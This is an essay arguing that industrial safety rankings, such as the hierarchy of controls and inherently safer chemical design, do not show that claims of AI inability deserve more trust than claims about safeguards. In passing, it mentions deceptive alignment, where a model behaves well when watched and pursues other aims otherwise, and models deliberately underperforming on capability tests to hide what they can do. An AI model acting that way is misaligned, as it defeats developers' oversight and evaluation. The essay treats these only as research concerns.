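# The hierarchy of controls and inherent safety as precedents for ranking AI safety claims

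## The argument from industrial safety to AI claims

Industrial safety is the practice of preventing injury, illness and damage from machines, chemicals, stored energy and ways of working. Its branches share a preference for removing the source of a danger, and for relying on guards, procedures and protective clothing only where that isn't possible. Workplace safety officers, chemical engineers and nuclear engineers each have their own version of this ranking.

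Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have to justify releasing systems that might help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do the harmful thing, or can grant that it is able and argue that safeguards will stop it. The first argument seems much like saying that a hazard has been removed, and the second like saying that a guard rail is in place. If the resemblance holds, industrial practice might give a reason to trust claims of inability more than claims about safeguards. The comparison already has some standing in the field. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), several authors treat AI safety as continuous with safety engineering, though some of them mean only that AI developers should apply its lessons.

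### Hazard, risk and safety case

*Hazard and Risk*, a guide from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), defines a hazard as any source of potential harm. Knives, benzene and wet floors are all hazards. Risk is the chance that a hazard will hurt someone, together with how badly. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 also combines the two, while CCOHS defines risk as the chance of harm and lists severity among the factors that influence it. The usual teaching example, repeated in SHP, a British magazine for safety practitioners, is a tiger in a cage. The tiger is the hazard, and the cage leaves little risk to visitors even though the animal is as dangerous as before.

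A control is any measure against a hazard. For a tiger in a zoo, controls include the bars, the keeper's locking routine, and the sign telling visitors to stay back. Sending the tiger away would be the most thorough control available. In AI, controls are usually called safeguards. Examples are a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a monitor that flags suspicious use, a limit on who has access, and training a model to refuse certain requests.

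Safety-critical industries often require a company to set out its reasoning about hazards and controls in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case includes the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The paper's illustrative objective for an AI system is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer must argue that it is safe. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Practitioners mostly think they work, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence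 either way, and critics worry that safety cases create false assurance.

Scope, the last of the four parts, matters because "the cage is safe for visitors on the path" and "the cage is safe" are different claims, and a safety case has to specify which one it supports.

### The infant, the prisoner and the honest man

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use a story about a robber and a diamond to sort arguments that an AI system is safe. The robber stands for the AI system, and the theft for any outcome the developer has to rule out. Each kind of argument corresponds to a reason to believe the diamond won't be stolen.

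An inability claim is that a model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with its restrictions removed. In the same way, a diamond would be safe on an open table if the only robber were an infant who cannot yet walk. Clymer and colleagues hold that the claim should remain true even if the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify it. For example, a safety case template for cyberattacks includes the claim that the system would give attackers using conventional methods no uplift in any realistic setting, "even absent safeguards".

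Or the robber is an able-bodied adult in jail, who could take the diamond if the walls didn't stop him. Clymer and colleagues call the AI counterpart a control argument. It depends on restrictions around the model, such as monitoring or an isolated computing environment. It also assumes that the weights stay secure, since a thief with his own copy of the model could run it without the monitor. A safeguard claim in the wider sense is the claim that a capable model will not cause the harm because something people have done to it or around it prevents this. It therefore also covers measures that developers train into the model.

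The robber may also be free and able to steal the diamond but not do so. Clymer and colleagues call this trustworthiness. It is a propensity claim, meaning that the model could cause the harm but does not tend to. Their story also includes the head of a security firm who vouches for the diamond, but his case concerns whose judgement to accept and adds no new kind of fact about the robber. Buhl and colleagues draw much the same division between arguments that a system is not capable enough to do harm, that effective safeguards are in place, and that the system will not use its capabilities to do harm.

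The line between safeguard claims and propensity claims is less sharp than the story of the prisoner and the honest man suggests. Clymer and colleagues list resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, as a sign of trustworthiness, but a developer who trained the model to refuse would call the refusals a safeguard. A claim is best classified by what it rests on. It is a safeguard claim if it rests on a measure someone applied to prevent the harm, and a propensity claim if it rests on how the model tends to behave, whatever the cause, so a single piece of training can support both.

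### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument from industrial practice to AI claims can be put briefly.

1. Industrial safety ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it.
2. To make an inability claim is to assert that the hazard is absent.
3. To make a safeguard claim is to assert that the hazard is present and guarded.
4. Therefore an inability claim deserves more trust than a safeguard claim.

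This argument is a reconstruction from several sources and should not be attributed to any of them. The ranking itself has the best published support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI the order of preference in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The paper explains the assumption behind this order, which is that measures built into the product are likely to keep working, whereas even a good guard can fail or be defeated, and people may ignore instructions. It therefore arranges AI mitigations by how deep they reach, from the training data, through the model and the system around it, to the wider ecosystem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise makes eliminating hazards the first line of defence for frontier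 AI and reducing risk the fallback.

Both papers rank measures that developers might take. Neither ranks inability claims above safeguard claims, and Ziosi and colleagues in effect warn against inferring a ranking of claims from a ranking of measures. They write that filtering dangerous material out of the training data resembles inherently safe design, but that its value depends on whether it can deliver reliable and demonstrable risk reduction in practice. A developer could therefore adopt a top-ranked measure and still have poor evidence that it worked.

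One weakness of the middle steps is that they treat the dangerous capability as the hazard. This usage is common and reasonable, but Feakins and colleagues work through two hazardous events. One is a model's capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues different aims when it can. If bad aims are a hazard in their own right, then a capable model with good aims lacks that hazard, and the propensity claim deserves the top rank as much as the inability claim does. The industrial ranking cannot settle this, because someone has to decide what the hazard is before applying the ranking.

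Even if capability is the hazard and steps 1 to 3 are all true, step 4 does not follow. The hierarchy of controls ranks measures, which are things people do. *Hierarchy of Controls*, the version published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a preferred order of actions and ranks elimination first because no exposure can then occur. That reason holds if the hazard is really gone. But step 4 ranks assertions, which one person makes and another has to believe or doubt, and the CDC's reason has no bearing on how the second person finds out whether the hazard is gone.

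Suppose, in the zoo example, that one keeper tells a visitor the cage on the left is empty, and another tells her the tiger on the right is securely locked in. She may reasonably prefer to walk past an empty cage, but which keeper she should believe depends on whether the first looked in the sleeping den and whether the second tried the lock. To get from her preference to step 4, the argument needs a further premise, something like the claim that if one state of affairs is safer than another, a report of the safer one is more credible. Hardly anyone would accept that premise if it were stated outright, and it has roughly the form of wishful thinking.

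In a factory, the gap between eliminating a hazard and knowing that it is gone is easy to miss, because the two usually happen together. A manager who stops buying a solvent and has the drums taken off the site knows that it has been removed. An inability claim about an AI model is usually based on tests in which the model failed to do something dangerous, not on an act of removal. Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint about AI safety cases in general. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash. On that view, failing to find dangerous behavior is one part of a safety argument, and a developer who offers it alone is drawing the industrial conclusion without the process that justifies it.

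### Three meanings of "stronger"

The argument owes much of its plausibility to the word "stronger", which people use for inability claims in at least three senses.

One claim can be stronger than another in the sense that it describes a more desirable situation. The owner of the diamond would rather the robber be an infant than a prisoner. The industrial ranking applies in this sense, and it guides what to aim for while the design can still be chosen.

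A claim can also be stronger because it covers more circumstances. The infant is harmless inside or outside the vault, but the prisoner is harmless only as long as the prison works. Clymer and colleagues make this point when they write that an inability argument holds regardless of the other features of the environment. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, such a claim has a wider scope.

A claim can also be stronger because the evidence for it is better. The robber story is a little misleading here, since anyone can see that an infant is an infant. If the owner had visited the prison and inspected the locks, but had only heard from a friend that some other robber was a baby, he should trust the prison more. An AI model's abilities are harder to see. Clymer and colleagues point out that a clumsy prompt can hide what a model can do, and that a more advanced system might deliberately underperform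 on a test.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the content of a safety claim from the confidence it deserves. They use the example of a forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose record shows that such forecasts fail one time in twenty. The claim is that tomorrow will be sunny, and the 95 per cent confidence describes how reliable her forecasting is. They suggest that a developer can claim that a deployed system poses no cyber risk, and accept that confidence in such a sweeping claim may be lower. Alternatively, the developer can claim that harm above a stated size has no more than a stated probability, and may be able to defend that with more confidence.

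Width of coverage and weight of evidence in fact pull against each other, and a little probability theory makes this exact. Let A be the claim that a model cannot cause a certain harm in any realistic setting. Let B be the claim that the same model will not cause it in one particular deployment, with the safeguards running. If A is true, B is true as well, provided that the deployment is a realistic one and the safeguards add no danger of their own. B can be true when A is false. It follows that

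P(A) ≤ P(B)

so on the same evidence about the same model, nobody can consistently be more confident of the inability than of the safe outcome. B is not quite a safeguard claim, since a safeguard claim also credits the safeguards with the result. The inequality also says nothing about comparisons between different models. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and an inability claim about GPT-2 is surely more credible than a safeguard claim about a system that could design weapons. The credit for that goes to GPT-2's enormous margin, though, and none of it to the form of the claim.

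Evidence for inability is hard to obtain in ordinary cases too. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyberattack inability case with seven components and calculated that one must be 99.3 per cent sure of each component to be 95 per cent sure of the whole, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. This assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them, and they note that a case with several separate lines of support might not need such high confidence in each component. A complete safety case has far more than seven components, so under the same assumptions each would need even higher confidence.

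Clymer and colleagues rate arguments by "maximum strength", meaning the most confidence an argument could give an evaluator, which is not the kind of ranking step 4 needs. Tests for dangerous capabilities, the main evidence for inability, get the top mark for strength if the developer shows a large margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. The same tests get the lowest mark for scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities. The three arguments they rate highest on practicality, strength and scalability taken together include monitoring, which is a safeguard, but not capability testing.

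## How the hierarchy of controls ranks measures, and the evidence for it

Industrial safety ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it. In workplaces, this ranking is called the hierarchy of controls, and it lists five kinds of measure in order of preference. The best-known version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research institute within the CDC. Its levels, from the top, are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

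### One solvent at five levels

A workshop that stamps metal parts might wash off the grease in an open bath of trichloroethylene, a solvent that can cause cancer. Workers at the bath would breathe the vapour.

The owner eliminates the hazard if he changes the stamping process so that the parts come out clean, and gets rid of the solvent. He substitutes if he keeps the washing step but uses a water-based detergent. The CDC warns that a substitute can bring its own risks. A hot alkaline detergent can burn skin, for instance, so he has to compare its risks with the solvent's to know whether the change is an improvement.

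Engineering controls leave the solvent in use and put something between it and the workers, such as a sealed washing machine that extracts the vapour. According to the CDC, the best engineering controls are part of the equipment's original design, need little action from the user and prevent tampering. A lid that workers can prop open does not meet the last condition.

Administrative controls change the work around the bath but not the bath itself. The owner could rotate workers so that each spends fewer hours near the vapour, or keep everyone else out of the room. The bottom level is protective equipment, here respirators and gloves. The vapour still reaches the worker's face, and the respirator has to stop it.

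### Why the order runs this way

Each step down the hierarchy leaves more for people to get right every day. After a workplace stops using a solvent, people only have to remember not to buy it again. A sealed machine needs maintenance. A respirator has to fit, the worker has to keep it on while talking to a colleague, and somebody has to change the filter before it is full.

Occasional lapses in wearing a respirator add up. Suppose a worker wears hers correctly on 99 per cent of shifts, and that lapses are independent. Her chance of having no lapses over a year of 250 shifts is 0.99 to the 250th power, or about 8 per cent. A workshop with twenty such workers can expect about fifty lapses a year. An extraction fan has far fewer occasions to fail, but one failure exposes all twenty people at once.

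The CDC gives much the same reason for its order, that the top three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction". *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) sets out three assumptions behind most versions of the hierarchy. One is that accidents come from exposure to particular hazards, so removing the hazard should work best. Another is that people make mistakes. The third is that higher measures are usually harder to design and put in place, which helps to explain why the order needs to be written down, since managers would choose the top measures without being told if they were also the easy ones. The CDC adds that elimination may be the simplest and cheapest option while a process is still being designed, but among the hardest once it is running.

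The CDC bases the order on "general effectiveness". The hierarchy ranks kinds of measure, and each kind has good and bad examples, so a neglected extraction hood may well protect people less than a strict respirator programme does.

### Where the order came from, and who requires it

The preference began in industrial hygiene, the profession that deals with harmful exposures at work, such as dust and fumes. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) describes the control of health hazards as the basic tenet of that profession, and says that safety specialists later applied the same preference to accidents. Preventing an accident usually means controlling a release of energy, as when a person falls or a blade moves. The solvent is therefore a more typical case for the hierarchy than a fall from a ladder, even though much of the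 research concerns injuries.

The order is older than the upside-down pyramid that now illustrates it. The CDC archive holds the drawing as a figure in a NIOSH guide of December 2016, with a credit to NIOSH in 2015. The European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety at work already required employers to avoid risks, combat the remaining ones at source, replace the dangerous with the less dangerous, and put collective protection ahead of individual protection.

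Two standards use a similar order in different settings. ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, requires an organisation to have a process for eliminating hazards and reducing risks that follows the five levels from the top. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense standard for the safety of military systems, designers should first try to eliminate the hazard through design choices, and failing that, alter the design to reduce the risk. The next options are built-in safety devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. When a programme cannot eliminate a hazard, the military standard lets it weigh cost, schedule and performance, so it must consider the options in order, but a low-ranked measure can still be acceptable. Chemical engineers and nuclear regulators have their own rankings, with different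 categories.

### What the Campbell review found

Standards show that the ranking is accepted, which isn't evidence that it is correct. The broadest test of it is the review by Dyreborg and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. Their last search was on 9 July 2015, so the review includes no studies from the past eleven years.

The searches returned more than 60,000 references. After removing duplicates, the reviewers worked in pairs to screen 42,927 of them, and read 485 in full. Studies qualified if they evaluated a measure against accidents at work and reported injuries or a close proxy, such as unsafe behaviour. The reviewers excluded 94 studies that only compared one group before and after a change, because injuries might have fallen anyway. The review included 100 studies of 120 measures. Researchers assigned the measure at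 random in 16 studies, and in 30 they compared groups with and without the measure, before and after it was introduced. The other 54 studies tracked injuries over a series of dates, 24 of them without a comparison group. Dyreborg and colleagues rated 38 of the 120 evaluations as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low.

The table gives some of their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the odds of injury. The 95 per cent confidence interval is in brackets, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

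| Measure | Who received it | Odds ratio for injury |
|---|---|---|
| Safer containers for used needles | Hospital staff | 0.18 (0.11–0.29) for injuries from containers; 0.85 (0.74–0.99) for all sharps injuries |
| Needles with a safety device | Hospital staff (randomised) | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Safer box cutter | Young, inexperienced workers | 0.51 (0.19–1.37) |
| Training with box cutters | Young, inexperienced workers | 0.91 (0.39–2.12) |
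| Felling machines in place of chainsaws | West Virginia loggers | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
| Training and site visits | West Virginia loggers | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |
| Classes and coaching on back injuries | US postal workers (randomised) | 1.11 (0.90–1.37) |
| Driver training | Swedish telephone company drivers | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Group discussions about road safety | Swedish telephone company drivers | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |

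Dyreborg and colleagues report a pooled odds ratio of 0.28 (0.10–0.75) for engineering controls within a year of the change. They call the evidence strong, but the figure apparently rests on only two studies, of the needle containers and the box cutter, because combining their results by the review's own method gives exactly the same result. They judged the behavioural studies too varied to pool, and concluded from the individual studies that behavioural approaches do little or nothing to prevent injuries, apart from limited evidence that safety training has a moderate effect after one to three years. Teaching and education, which they class as an attempt to change attitudes, gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.90 (0.56–1.46).

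The logging results are the strongest evidence in the table for the ranking. Companies that replaced chainsaws with felling machines cut their odds of injury by nearly three quarters, while a programme of training and site visits in the same industry and state had no measurable effect. However, the companies chose whether to buy the machines, and those that could afford them may have been safer for other reasons. The box cutter results also favour the ranking, but both intervals are so wide that the study can't show whether the new tool worked better than the training, or whether either had any effect.

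Other results don't fit the order. The Swedish drivers who discussed road safety in small groups had roughly half the accidents of their comparison group, a larger drop than the randomised trial of safety needles could show. In a Norwegian metalworking plant, management made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and were still low ten years later. That measure combined the two lowest levels of the hierarchy, and few engineering controls in the review did better. The study had no comparison group, but a 93 per cent fall that lasts a decade is unlikely to be due to chance.

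Some of the gap between engineering and behavioural measures may also come from how researchers measured the effects. An engineering control usually targets one hazard, and researchers then count injuries from that hazard. Training often aims to prevent every kind of injury at a workplace, so a real improvement in one kind can be hard to detect in the total. For example, the needle containers cut container injuries by about four fifths, but all sharps injuries by about 15 per cent in the same hospitals. Dyreborg and colleagues point out the difference in targets but don't adjust for it when they compare the categories.

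### Whether people have to act

The hierarchy places some measures above others because they depend less on what people do, and the review contains some direct evidence on this. In two studies, hospitals introduced safer needles and took the old ones away, and needlestick injuries fell by 80 per cent in one and 51 per cent in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safer syringes and needleless drips but left the old devices within reach, and injuries fell by only 22 per cent. All three interventions count as engineering controls, so the comparison suggests that leaving staff a choice can matter as much as a measure's level in the hierarchy.

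Dyreborg and colleagues call a control passive if it works without a worker's decision to use it. Chemical engineers use the word in a related but narrower sense. In the controlled studies, passive controls had a pooled odds ratio of 0.31 (0.24–0.42). The studies that tracked injuries over time give less reason for confidence, with 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. These two estimates are practically the same, and the passive one is slightly worse, although Dyreborg and colleagues read them as a sign that passive controls work better.

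The effects also seem to weaken with time. The review found strong evidence that engineering controls have a moderate effect for up to three years after the change, but only limited evidence of a small effect after that. A pump can wear out, for example, or a new manager can go back to buying the old needles because they are cheaper.

Dyreborg and colleagues often couldn't tell whether workers had received a safety measure or taken it up. They rated a quarter of the studies at high risk of bias for this reason, and another 30 per cent gave too little information to judge. In one of these studies, it was unclear whether the hospital had removed its old needles. So outsiders can be as unsure whether a physical measure near the top of the hierarchy is in place as they are about a training course.

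### How many studies tested elimination

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude in their review that the most effective measures "eliminate risk at the source", through engineering or by keeping workers away from the hazard. They put elimination, substitution and engineering controls into one category, so their results can't show which of the three works best or support ranking elimination above the other two. They also count surgeons' double gloves and firefighters' uniforms as engineering controls, although the NIOSH list would place both under protective equipment. They did not find the hierarchy useful as a general model, because it has no good place for legislation or a firm's safety climate.

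None of the 16 engineering studies they describe tested a measure that removed a hazard outright. The closest are needleless drips, which remove some of the needles on a ward, and felling machines, which do most of the cutting in place of chainsaws. Both replace one way of working with another that has its own hazards.

Elimination's top rank therefore rests on reasoning. If there is no trichloroethylene on the site, nobody there can inhale it, and proving that takes no trial. The reasoning doesn't cover whatever replaces the solvent. This is awkward for the comparison with AI, because a developer who says a model lacks a dangerous capability is appealing to elimination, the level for which the review has no direct test. Evidence that sealed machines outperform training courses would, if anything, favour well-designed safeguards over poorly designed ones.

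Newer research has not filled the gap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), written by researchers at RAND Europe, was meant to continue the Campbell review. The researchers found 53 reviews published from 2015 onwards. Twelve covered education and training and twelve covered reducing exposure or protective equipment, but only four covered technology and engineering. They describe the evidence as sparse and uneven, with many studies measuring outcomes such as safety knowledge instead of injuries. They asked which reviews exist and how good the underlying evidence is, so the report doesn't offer a new comparison of the levels.

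### The objection from health care

Hospitals have borrowed the hierarchy from industry, but some health researchers think it fits healthcare poorly. Liberati and colleagues studied clinical teams in four NHS hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The teams had learned Safer Clinical Systems, a method for finding hazards before anyone came to harm. Two teams worked on catching sepsis and blood clots early, and the other two worked on medication errors. The four teams planned 42 measures. Two researchers independently sorted these into the NIOSH levels, agreed on 85.7 per cent of them, and settled the rest by discussion with a third researcher.

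Of the 42 measures, 35 were administrative controls, six were engineering controls, one was a substitution and none was an elimination. In the substitution, a hospital replaced its assorted pumps for preventing blood clots with a standard model. By the usual reading of the hierarchy, five out of six measures were weak. Hospitals may be bad at designing safety measures, but Liberati and colleagues think it at least as likely that the ranking doesn't suit hospitals.

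Their main complaint is that the categories are based on surface features and hide differences in quality. The 35 administrative controls included a trolley stocked with everything needed to treat sepsis, a pharmacist on the ward who checked medicines and talked staff through their mistakes, and a poster naming the best performer of the month. Few people would expect these to be equally useful. Training can likewise mean a lecture or a realistic simulation with the whole team, and some successful health care programmes have relied heavily on training.

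They also object that the hierarchy doesn't consider how well a measure fits the hazard, or whether managers and respected clinicians back it. A computer system that blocks unsafe prescriptions ranks above an improved handover between shifts, but the handover is the better measure if patients are being harmed because the night staff don't know what the day staff did.

Clinical teams also rarely reach the top of the hierarchy for a reason that Liberati and colleagues don't give. Sepsis and blood clots often arrive with the patient or develop during an illness, and the teams were dealing with the danger that staff would miss them. Removing the hazard at source would mean removing the illness. Teams are left trying to make staff notice sooner, and most ways of doing that count as administrative.

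Liberati and colleagues classified the 42 measures but did not test whether any of them reduced harm, which weakens the objection. They can show that the label "weak" covers very different things, but they rely on other studies, of training and teamwork, for evidence that measures ranked low worked as well as those ranked high.

### A default order

Researchers still use the ranking to grade safety measures in health care. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally (a co-author of the 2017 study), Sutton and colleagues (2026) graded 39 recommendations from England's national body for investigating patient safety, using a related scale from the US Veterans Health Administration. They rated 36 as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. They accept that a national body may be right to recommend policies and training and expect hospitals to turn these into stronger measures,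 but their interviews suggest that this seldom goes smoothly. Some investigators said they had softened recommendations after the organisations receiving them called the originals unachievable. The shortage of strong measures may therefore partly reflect cost and politics, and is little evidence of which measures would work.

In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) applied the hierarchy to investigation reports from one English mental health trust. They compared seven reports that looked for the root cause of an incident with seven that used a newer approach, which examines how the parts of a service interact. The newer reports scored better for quality and involved patients and families more, but in both sets most of the proposed solutions were administrative controls. As in the study of the four hospitals, the solutions were graded using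 the hierarchy, so the grades can't be evidence that the hierarchy is right.

Defenders of the ranking can reply that it was only ever a default order for considering measures. Liberati and colleagues partly agree. They think the hierarchy may be useful for brainstorming, and they cite a tool built by Card and colleagues that takes a team through the types of measure one by one after it has assessed a risk. Teams that used the tool came up with more options and more varied ones. Liberati and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Fred Manuele, who would make the hierarchy one part of a larger decision process. They note that training may do more good than new equipment if a hazard exists because staff don't know a procedure.

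Treating the hierarchy as a default answers most of the objections, but it also makes the hierarchy a weaker claim. The workshop owner has to explain why he can't do without the solvent before he orders respirators, but he can't tell from the ranking whether the respirators fit or whether the new detergent is safer than what it replaced.

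## Inherently safer design in chemical plants

Chemical engineers call their preference for removing hazards inherently safer design. They first try to reduce the hazards in the plant itself, as the workshop owner does by giving up a solvent, and only then add equipment and procedures to contain what remains. But a chemical plant can hold enough of a substance to kill people several kilometres away, and sometimes that substance is the product. Engineers have therefore had to work out what counts as removing a hazard, and how much a company has shown when it says it has removed one.

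### Flixborough and Kletz's lecture

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, in the east of England, killed 28 people. The plant made an ingredient of nylon from cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol. Hot cyclohexane flowed under pressure through a row of reactors, but only a small part of it reacted on each pass, so the rest had to be pumped through again. Engineers had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The pipe broke, and tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped as a cloud of vapour and ignited.

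A properly designed pipe would have prevented the explosion, but a more efficient reaction would have made any broken pipe less dangerous, because the plant would have needed less cyclohexane in circulation. Engineers call the amount of hazardous material in a plant its inventory.

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) treats the lecture as the first full statement of inherently safer design. Kletz challenged the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material, and asked whether processes had to run at such high temperatures and pressures. He called the alternative "intrinsically safer". Engineers later changed the word to "inherently" because "intrinsically safe" already had a meaning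 for electrical equipment.

Kletz's position was milder than his title. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer, quotes him in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Kletz did not want to ban plants with large inventories. He expected that alternative processes would take time and often prove impossible, and he was sure that good design and operation could keep a large inventory under control. Designers had usually accepted whatever amount the design called for, so he asked them to "make a low inventory one of our aims". The founder of the idea was therefore willing to trust well-run protective systems, and he ranked the order in which a designer should consider the options.

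### The four strategies

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, sorts the ways of making a plant inherently safer into four strategies.

Minimising means keeping less of the hazardous material or using smaller equipment. Manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in stirred vessels that held about a tonne. They later moved to small continuous reactors that held about a kilogram at any moment, and output stayed high because the liquid passed through in minutes.

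Substitution means using a less hazardous material or reaction. For example, a paint maker who replaces a flammable solvent with water removes the solvent's fire hazard.

Moderation means keeping the same material in a less hazardous form, for instance by diluting or cooling it. If a tank leaks, ammonia stored cold at atmospheric pressure boils off slowly, while ammonia stored warm under pressure comes out as a jet. The National Research Council also counts siting a plant far from people as moderation.

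Simplifying means removing complexity that the process doesn't need. If two tanks have no reason to exchange liquid, an engineer can remove the pipe between them so that no operator can open its valve by mistake.

The hierarchy of controls gives elimination and substitution a level each, whereas chemical engineers include both in inherently safer design, along with measures that only reduce a hazard. A plant that halves its stock of poison is inherently safer, even though it still holds poison. An AI developer who uses "inherently safer" to mean that a danger is absent is therefore claiming more than a chemical engineer usually would.

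### Inherent, passive, active and procedural

Inherent measures rank first among four kinds of safety measure. Suppose a factory keeps a flammable solvent in a tank and feeds it into a reactor. The inherent measure would be to replace the solvent with water. A passive measure would be a dike around the tank, whose shape confines a spill without anything having to switch on or move. An active measure, such as a sprinkler or a control system that stops the flow before the reactor overflows, has to detect something or respond to it. A procedural measure relies on people, such as an operator trained to watch the reactor's level and shut off the feed when it gets too high.

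An automatic sprinkler would count as passive in the Campbell review of workplace injuries, since no worker has to decide to use it, but chemical engineers call it active because a sensor has to trip and water has to flow.

The National Research Council describes inherent and passive measures as generally the most robust, because they need the least monitoring or intervention. The workplace ranking rests on much the same reason. The Council's second reason is that, while all four kinds of measure can make the worst accident less likely, only inherent ones can guarantee that it is smaller. Even if all the protection fails and the whole inventory escapes in the worst possible weather, the amount of material on the site limits the harm.

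The boundaries between the categories are unclear. Some engineers would call a reactor inherently safer if it is strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, one that heats itself faster than the plant can cool it. Others would call it passive, because the pressure still builds up and the steel has to contain it. In CEP, Hendershot considers the dispute unimportant, because an appropriate design is appropriate whatever its label. That is reasonable advice for a designer, but the distinction matters more to someone who has to decide whether to believe a safety claim. The strong reactor is safe only while its walls are sound, so an inspector has to check them for corrosion.

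### Methyl isocyanate at Bhopal and Institute

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a liquid that boils at about 39 °C, reacts violently with water and gives off a vapour that destroys the lungs. Chemical companies used it to make carbamate pesticides, including carbaryl, which Union Carbide sold as Sevin. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of MIC at a plant in Bhopal, India, owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The reaction heated the tank, and the vapour drifted over the city and killed thousands of people. Estimates of the death toll still differ widely, as do accounts of how the water got in.

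The plant had several systems that could have reduced the release, but none worked as intended that night. A refrigeration unit should have kept the MIC cold enough to react slowly, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. The flare tower that should have burned off the gas was out of service because a section of its pipe was awaiting repair.

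Kletz later used Bhopal to show the benefits of his approach. The plant made MIC from other chemicals and then used it to make carbaryl, keeping a large stock of MIC for convenience. If the plant had used MIC as fast as it produced it, a leak could have released only what was in the pipes and reactors. The plant could also have avoided MIC altogether by combining the same raw materials in a different order. But one of those materials is phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, so this route would still have involved a toxic hazard.

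Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia. Later owners of that plant, the last of them Bayer CropScience, went on making and storing it for their own pesticides. On 28 August 2008 a runaway reaction burst a vessel in Bayer's unit for methomyl, another carbamate pesticide. The explosion killed two workers and threw heavy debris across the site. A tank holding several tonnes of MIC stood within range, behind a blast mat, but did not leak. In 2009 Bayer announced that it would cut its MIC inventory by 80 per cent, and in 2011 it gave up MIC production at Institute.

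The US Congress had meanwhile asked for the National Academies study. The committee had to examine how Bayer made MIC and its pesticides, and to compare its own analysis with the assessments by Bayer and the earlier owners. The National Research Council found that the companies had reduced the MIC inventory, ended above-ground storage, and added passive, active and procedural safety measures. But they had not explicitly worked through the four strategies in their assessments. Earlier owners had identified processes that needed less MIC and rejected them because of cost, technical limits and product purity.

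These were ordinary business reasons, and the committee did not think a better method would always have overridden them. It warned that an assessment of inherent safety often fails to produce a clear and feasible way forward, and that a company may find complete elimination too expensive when a well-designed passive system is affordable. The chemical stayed at Institute for more than twenty-five years after Bhopal, which was about as strong an argument for removing a chemical as industry has ever had.

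The events of 2008 also show the difference between two of the meanings of "stronger". By relying on the mat, Bayer in effect made a safeguard claim, which held up in the explosion. But that was only one test, and debris on a different path might have given a different result. After Bayer gave up MIC, the town no longer had to rely on the mat, which is a better situation and covers more circumstances. Whether a statement about that situation deserves more belief depends on how an outsider would check it.

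### Safer, but never safe

CCPS warns against calling any process "inherently safe". Kletz and Paul Amyotte, his co-author on a later handbook, explained that engineers cannot remove all hazards. Petrol is the usual example. Its flammability is a hazard, but it is also what makes petrol useful as a fuel, so a refinery can hold less petrol at a time but cannot make it nonflammable.

The comparative is also necessary under the definition of inherently safer technology that CCPS wrote in 2010 for the US Department of Homeland Security, which was worried about terrorist attacks on chemical plants. Someone who calls a technology inherently safer has to say which technology they are comparing it with, which hazards they mean, where those hazards are and who could be affected. For example, they could say that for people living near the plant, a new process is inherently safer than the old one with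 regard to toxic gas. That claim leaves open whether the new process is more likely to catch fire.

Hendershot thinks it unlikely that any technology will ever be inherently safer for every hazard, because any change that reduces one hazard will affect others and may introduce new ones. In nuclear engineering, the word "inherent" also applies only to a specified hazard.

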